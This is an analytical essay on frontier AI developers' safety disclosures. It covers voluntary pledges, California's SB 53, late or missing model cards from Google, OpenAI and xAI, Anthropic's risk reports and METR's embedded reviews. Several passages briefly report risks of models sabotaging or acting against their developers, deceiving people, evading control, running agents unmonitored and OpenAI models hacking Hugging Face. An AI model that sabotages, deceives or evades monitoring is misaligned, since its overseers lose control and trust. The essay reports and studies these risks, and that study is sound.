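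Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus to cover them. The passages Ortutay quotes support this objection, even though the filing mentions human extinction. Anthropic warns that if safety measures fall behind, the results could include safety incidents, action by regulators and damage to its reputation, all of which could hurt the business. That warning is useful to investors, but someone living near a possible target would want to know what the model could do in tests and which safeguards had failed.

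Anthropic's extreme warnings were hardly new. Its founders had long spoken publicly about such dangers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a month earlier that AI might soon be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. The law made Anthropic put its warnings into a formal document, but it probably didn't make the company acknowledge the danger for the first time.

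The rules also affect developers unevenly. AI is Anthropic's whole business, so almost any serious failure of its models could matter to its investors. The same failure might barely affect the finances of Amazon or Alphabet, which have many other sources of income, so their lawyers could reasonably leave it out of their filings. A developer that remains private doesn't have to publish this kind of annual report. A disclosure code can include the same questions for all of them about a dangerous model, regardless of who owns it or how much money it makes.

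## Case histories of AI developers, before and after disclosure laws

In the spring of 2025, no law in force required an AI developer to publish a safety report with a new model. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all promised to publish such information. Within four months, each had released a model without a report or missed its own deadline. California's disclosure law took effect the following January, so the companies' later releases allow a rough comparison.

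### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to the security-testing company Promptfoo (2025). Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the model was not powerful enough for the White House promise to cover it. But Google published no model card. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement didn't mention safety.

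On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), for *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, there was still no report. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch. An AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called the model card "meager" and "worrisome".

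Google promised in the card to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. It published that report in June, about 12 weeks after the launch. Google put off its full report by calling the model a "preview", while the public was already using it.

Nolan and Kahn had also asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google didn't answer, although it had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders took part in its risk assessments. In August, after British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, Google told Fortune (2025) that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It also said it was fulfilling its public commitments, a claim that is hard to disprove because the White House text sets no date for publication.

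### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred the websites the model built to those of its predecessor, GPT-4o, 80% of the time. OpenAI didn't publish a system card and, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), didn't plan to write one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

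This may have broken the White House promise, depending on how the word "current" in its text is read. The promise required a report from OpenAI if "current" meant the frontier of July 2023, but probably not if it meant the frontier of April 2025, when stronger models existed.

OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later. By then, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, researchers had accused the company of lowering its standards. OpenAI replied that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it. It also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for its internal test results, and TechCrunch reports that OpenAI planned to publish such results more often.

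VentureBeat reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 at resisting tricks that people had written to make it break its rules, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, a similar academic test. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on StrongReject. Businesses had been able to build products on GPT-4.1 for a month before these results came out, and even a model behind the frontier can have a weakness that its customers need to know about.

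With a deadline, Google would have published its card sooner, but OpenAI still wouldn't have published one for GPT-4.1, because it denied that it had to. Getting that card would have required a clear rule about which models the code covered.

### xAI's safety framework

xAI met the Seoul deadline in February 2025 with an eight-page draft. According to All Global News, the draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and it didn't specify how the company would choose and carry out measures to reduce risk. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain exactly that. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months.

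The watchdog group the Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed the new deadline, 10 May (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July xAI released its flagship model Grok 4, again without a safety report. Fortune (2025) notes that xAI hadn't signed the White House commitments but had promised at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses.

xAI published a revised framework and a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, more than three months after its own deadline and about six weeks after the release. Critics had been complaining for weeks, but xAI had also just accepted the safety chapter of the EU code, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply that month. The dates fit any of these explanations.

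Other Seoul signatories didn't catch up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025 as METR had listed in March. If the Seoul commitments led companies to write frameworks, they seem to have done so only while a deadline was approaching. Meeting the deadline also didn't guarantee quality. The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta as well as xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

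### What can single cases establish?

One late card shows that a promise doesn't guarantee publication on time, but not how much a code achieves on average. These cases are also not a fair sample, because journalists write about missing cards and seldom about punctual ones. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without their promises; Google, for example, might have published its card in May or not at all.

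Critics could at least quote the promises. An article by Nolan and Kahn set out Google's commitments on 9 April, and Google released the model card a week later. But Google had already said it would release the card, so the article may have made little difference.

The timing of these cases fits the theory that companies disclose to head off a law. President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that growth should come before safety. OpenAI then published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and critics found Meta's safety report for Llama 4 too short. But competitive pressure to be first had also grown, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn. A weaker threat of regulation and stronger competition would both have worsened disclosure in the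 same months, and a handful of cases isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Publishing more than any code asked

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions and help cause a catastrophe. The report describes this risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

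No code called for such a report or for an outsider's published criticism of it. Bowman and colleagues called the report practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic took on those obligations in February 2026, when it revised the policy to include regular risk reports.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that this section of the February report, on AI that automates research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) also reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of a separate report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. METR's review may therefore have improved the public version, although Anthropic might have made the changes anyway.

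Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to sell. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed that filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists further admissions, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring.

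Most of the codes don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so signing them can't explain why Anthropic disclosed the unreleased model. The simplest theories of disclosure predict that companies will withhold bad news when they can, so they don't explain the report well either. One possible reason for the disclosure is that METR was reading the internal version, which would have made a large omission harder to hide. Anthropic also hopes to set a standard that rivals will follow, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top".

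### Rewriting a promise

Anthropic's February 2026 revision also dropped its pledge not to train more capable models without guaranteed safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public exchange about this between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

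Calvin also objected to Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which the company wrote to comply with California's law. He said it was weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company. Amodei gave the same defence.

Once a state can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, every ambitious promise in that framework becomes a legal risk. The developer then has good reason to write two documents. Its lawyers will want the enforceable one to promise as little as the law allows, and the company can keep its higher ambitions in a separate policy that nobody can enforce. Platforms similarly cut back their promises when the EU's disinformation code gained legal force.

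Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A reader comparing the two reports has to work out whether a risk has changed or only the threshold.

### What the new laws require

| Law | What developers must publish | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
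| California's SB 53 | A safety framework (large developers), and a report with each new frontier model | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, on terms close to California's | Due 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | A summary of training content; safety reports go to the AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

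SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when it releases each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved.

A deadline like that seems to rule out a delay like Google's. However, it doesn't apply when a company gives outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it, and a company might argue that a "preview" qualifies. GPT-4.1 is also an uncertain case, because OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train the model. But a court could at least establish that amount as a fact, which it could not do for whether a model is "frontier".

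The law also handles withheld information better than the codes do. A company may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger the public, but it must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so readers will often know that something is missing.

SB 53 covers fewer harms than the White House commitments do. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists events that count towards a "catastrophic risk", including expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Bias and privacy, which the White House commitments mention, are not on the list. Under the law, companies report serious safety incidents to a state office rather than to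 the public.

The fines are small. For the smallest company that must publish a framework, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably hurt a large developer's reputation more than its finances.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The Act has not yet taken effect, so any influence it has had on disclosure can only have come from companies preparing for it.

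OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it called for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert told Fortune that a stronger law might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. A company that already publishes safety reports also has a legitimate reason to want its rivals to do the same, because it bears the burden of disclosure whether or not they do.

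### A complaint under California's law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, this time with its safety report. OpenAI had promised in its framework to add safeguards to models with high hacking ability, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as such a model. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53 (Fortune (2026)).

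OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI had written in the safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone over long periods.

The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report to compare with it. Under a voluntary code, the dispute would have ended with OpenAI's reply, but SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to decide what the framework means. OpenAI's defence also shows how vague drafting can help a developer. If ambiguity protects a company in court, the law could lead developers to publish on time while promising less in each new version.

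### The same companies before and after

| Company | Before SB 53 took effect | After 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: card 22 days late. Gemini 3 Pro: card on release day | Gemini 3.1 Pro: card on release day |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: no card | GPT-5.3-Codex: card on release day |
| Anthropic | One safety policy, and a pilot risk report that no rule required | A revised policy, a separate compliance framework and regular risk reports |

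Google became more punctual with its model cards, but too early for SB 53 to be the whole explanation. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the latest version of the Gemini 3 Pro card 18 November 2025, which is also the model's release date according to Epoch AI. The law took effect six weeks later, but California's governor had signed it in September, so Google may have been preparing for it. Google may also have wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

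The comparison for OpenAI is weaker because it involves two different kinds of model. OpenAI usually published cards for its most capable models before the law existed, and GPT-5.3-Codex was one of its most capable models. A better test would be whether OpenAI now publishes a card on release day for a cheap, less capable model.

Anthropic's record is the hardest to assess. It published far more about risk in 2026 than in early 2025, mostly beyond what the law required, but it promised less in the documents it could be held to.

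### The EU code as enforcement begins

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the code gave a company a recognised way to show compliance, along with other benefits in its dealings with the regulator. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the code, while other companies could expect more requests for information. For the first year, it would also treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. None of these benefits depended on giving the public a better report.

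By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months. The EU took more than two years to fine X after X's duties under the Digital Services Act began, so the absence of an early fine would be weak evidence of how strictly the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Meta, which did not sign the code, has the same legal duties as the signatories. If its public safety documents keep pace with theirs, that would suggest the code adds little to the law, though Meta is only one company.

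### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's reviews in late 2026 provide a rare check on how public safety documents differ from their private versions. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

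Anthropic had meanwhile given METR much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. The results came out on 5 November.

| | October review | November assessment |
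|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | Anthropic's internal risk report | Eleven weeks inside the company |
| What Anthropic could do | Block publication or redact anything | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review and removed nothing from it. The redactions in November don't mean it had become more secretive, because METR had seen far more the second time and there was more to remove. Counting redactions would be a poor way to compare companies, since a company that shows its evaluators nothing sensitive will have nothing to redact.

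METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing.

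METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though METR said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. In its public August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but, like the vague messages in the laboratory games, less informative than it could have been, since Anthropic could have said "about two".

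In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. This disagreement matters because Anthropic itself decides when it has reached the threshold.

The Accord probably did not cause this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the Accord alongside the company's own pledge, but METR's staff had arrived seven weeks before anyone signed the Accord. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year, and early in 2026 it had assessed the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). The Accord may still lead companies that had no such arrangement to give evaluators similar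 access.

Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

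Unlike Gujarat's auditors, at least one of these evaluators, METR, doesn't depend on the company for a fee. But the developer still chooses its evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats their work. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference in October that evaluators' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

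### Pretraining figures published without a code

In November 2026 OpenAI published information that developers usually guard closely, and no code had asked for it. Before a model learns to follow instructions, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. This stage is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the *N* pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

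log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*.

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of about 1.39. At one in two, these would fall to 2 and about 0.69, so lower values are better.

OpenAI released the log-perplexity of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

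In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the jump, which is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measure barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement, because the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase.

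In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but argues that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. Sam Altman, the chief executive, linked the release to the Accord, whose signatories had agreed to develop standards. However, the Accord didn't require OpenAI to publish the figures, and OpenAI stood to gain from doing so, because they showed it improving quickly and because rivals that adopted its measure would be competing on terms it had chosen. The decision to publish fits Verrecchia's theory of costly disclosure.

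Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic published its figures on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI. In the same post, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. The quick response suggests that a rival's example can lead a company to disclose capability information without any industry code, although Anthropic may already have been preparing the figures.

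Neither company's perplexity figures show a model's risks, such as whether it would help someone build a weapon or hack a hospital. As the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.
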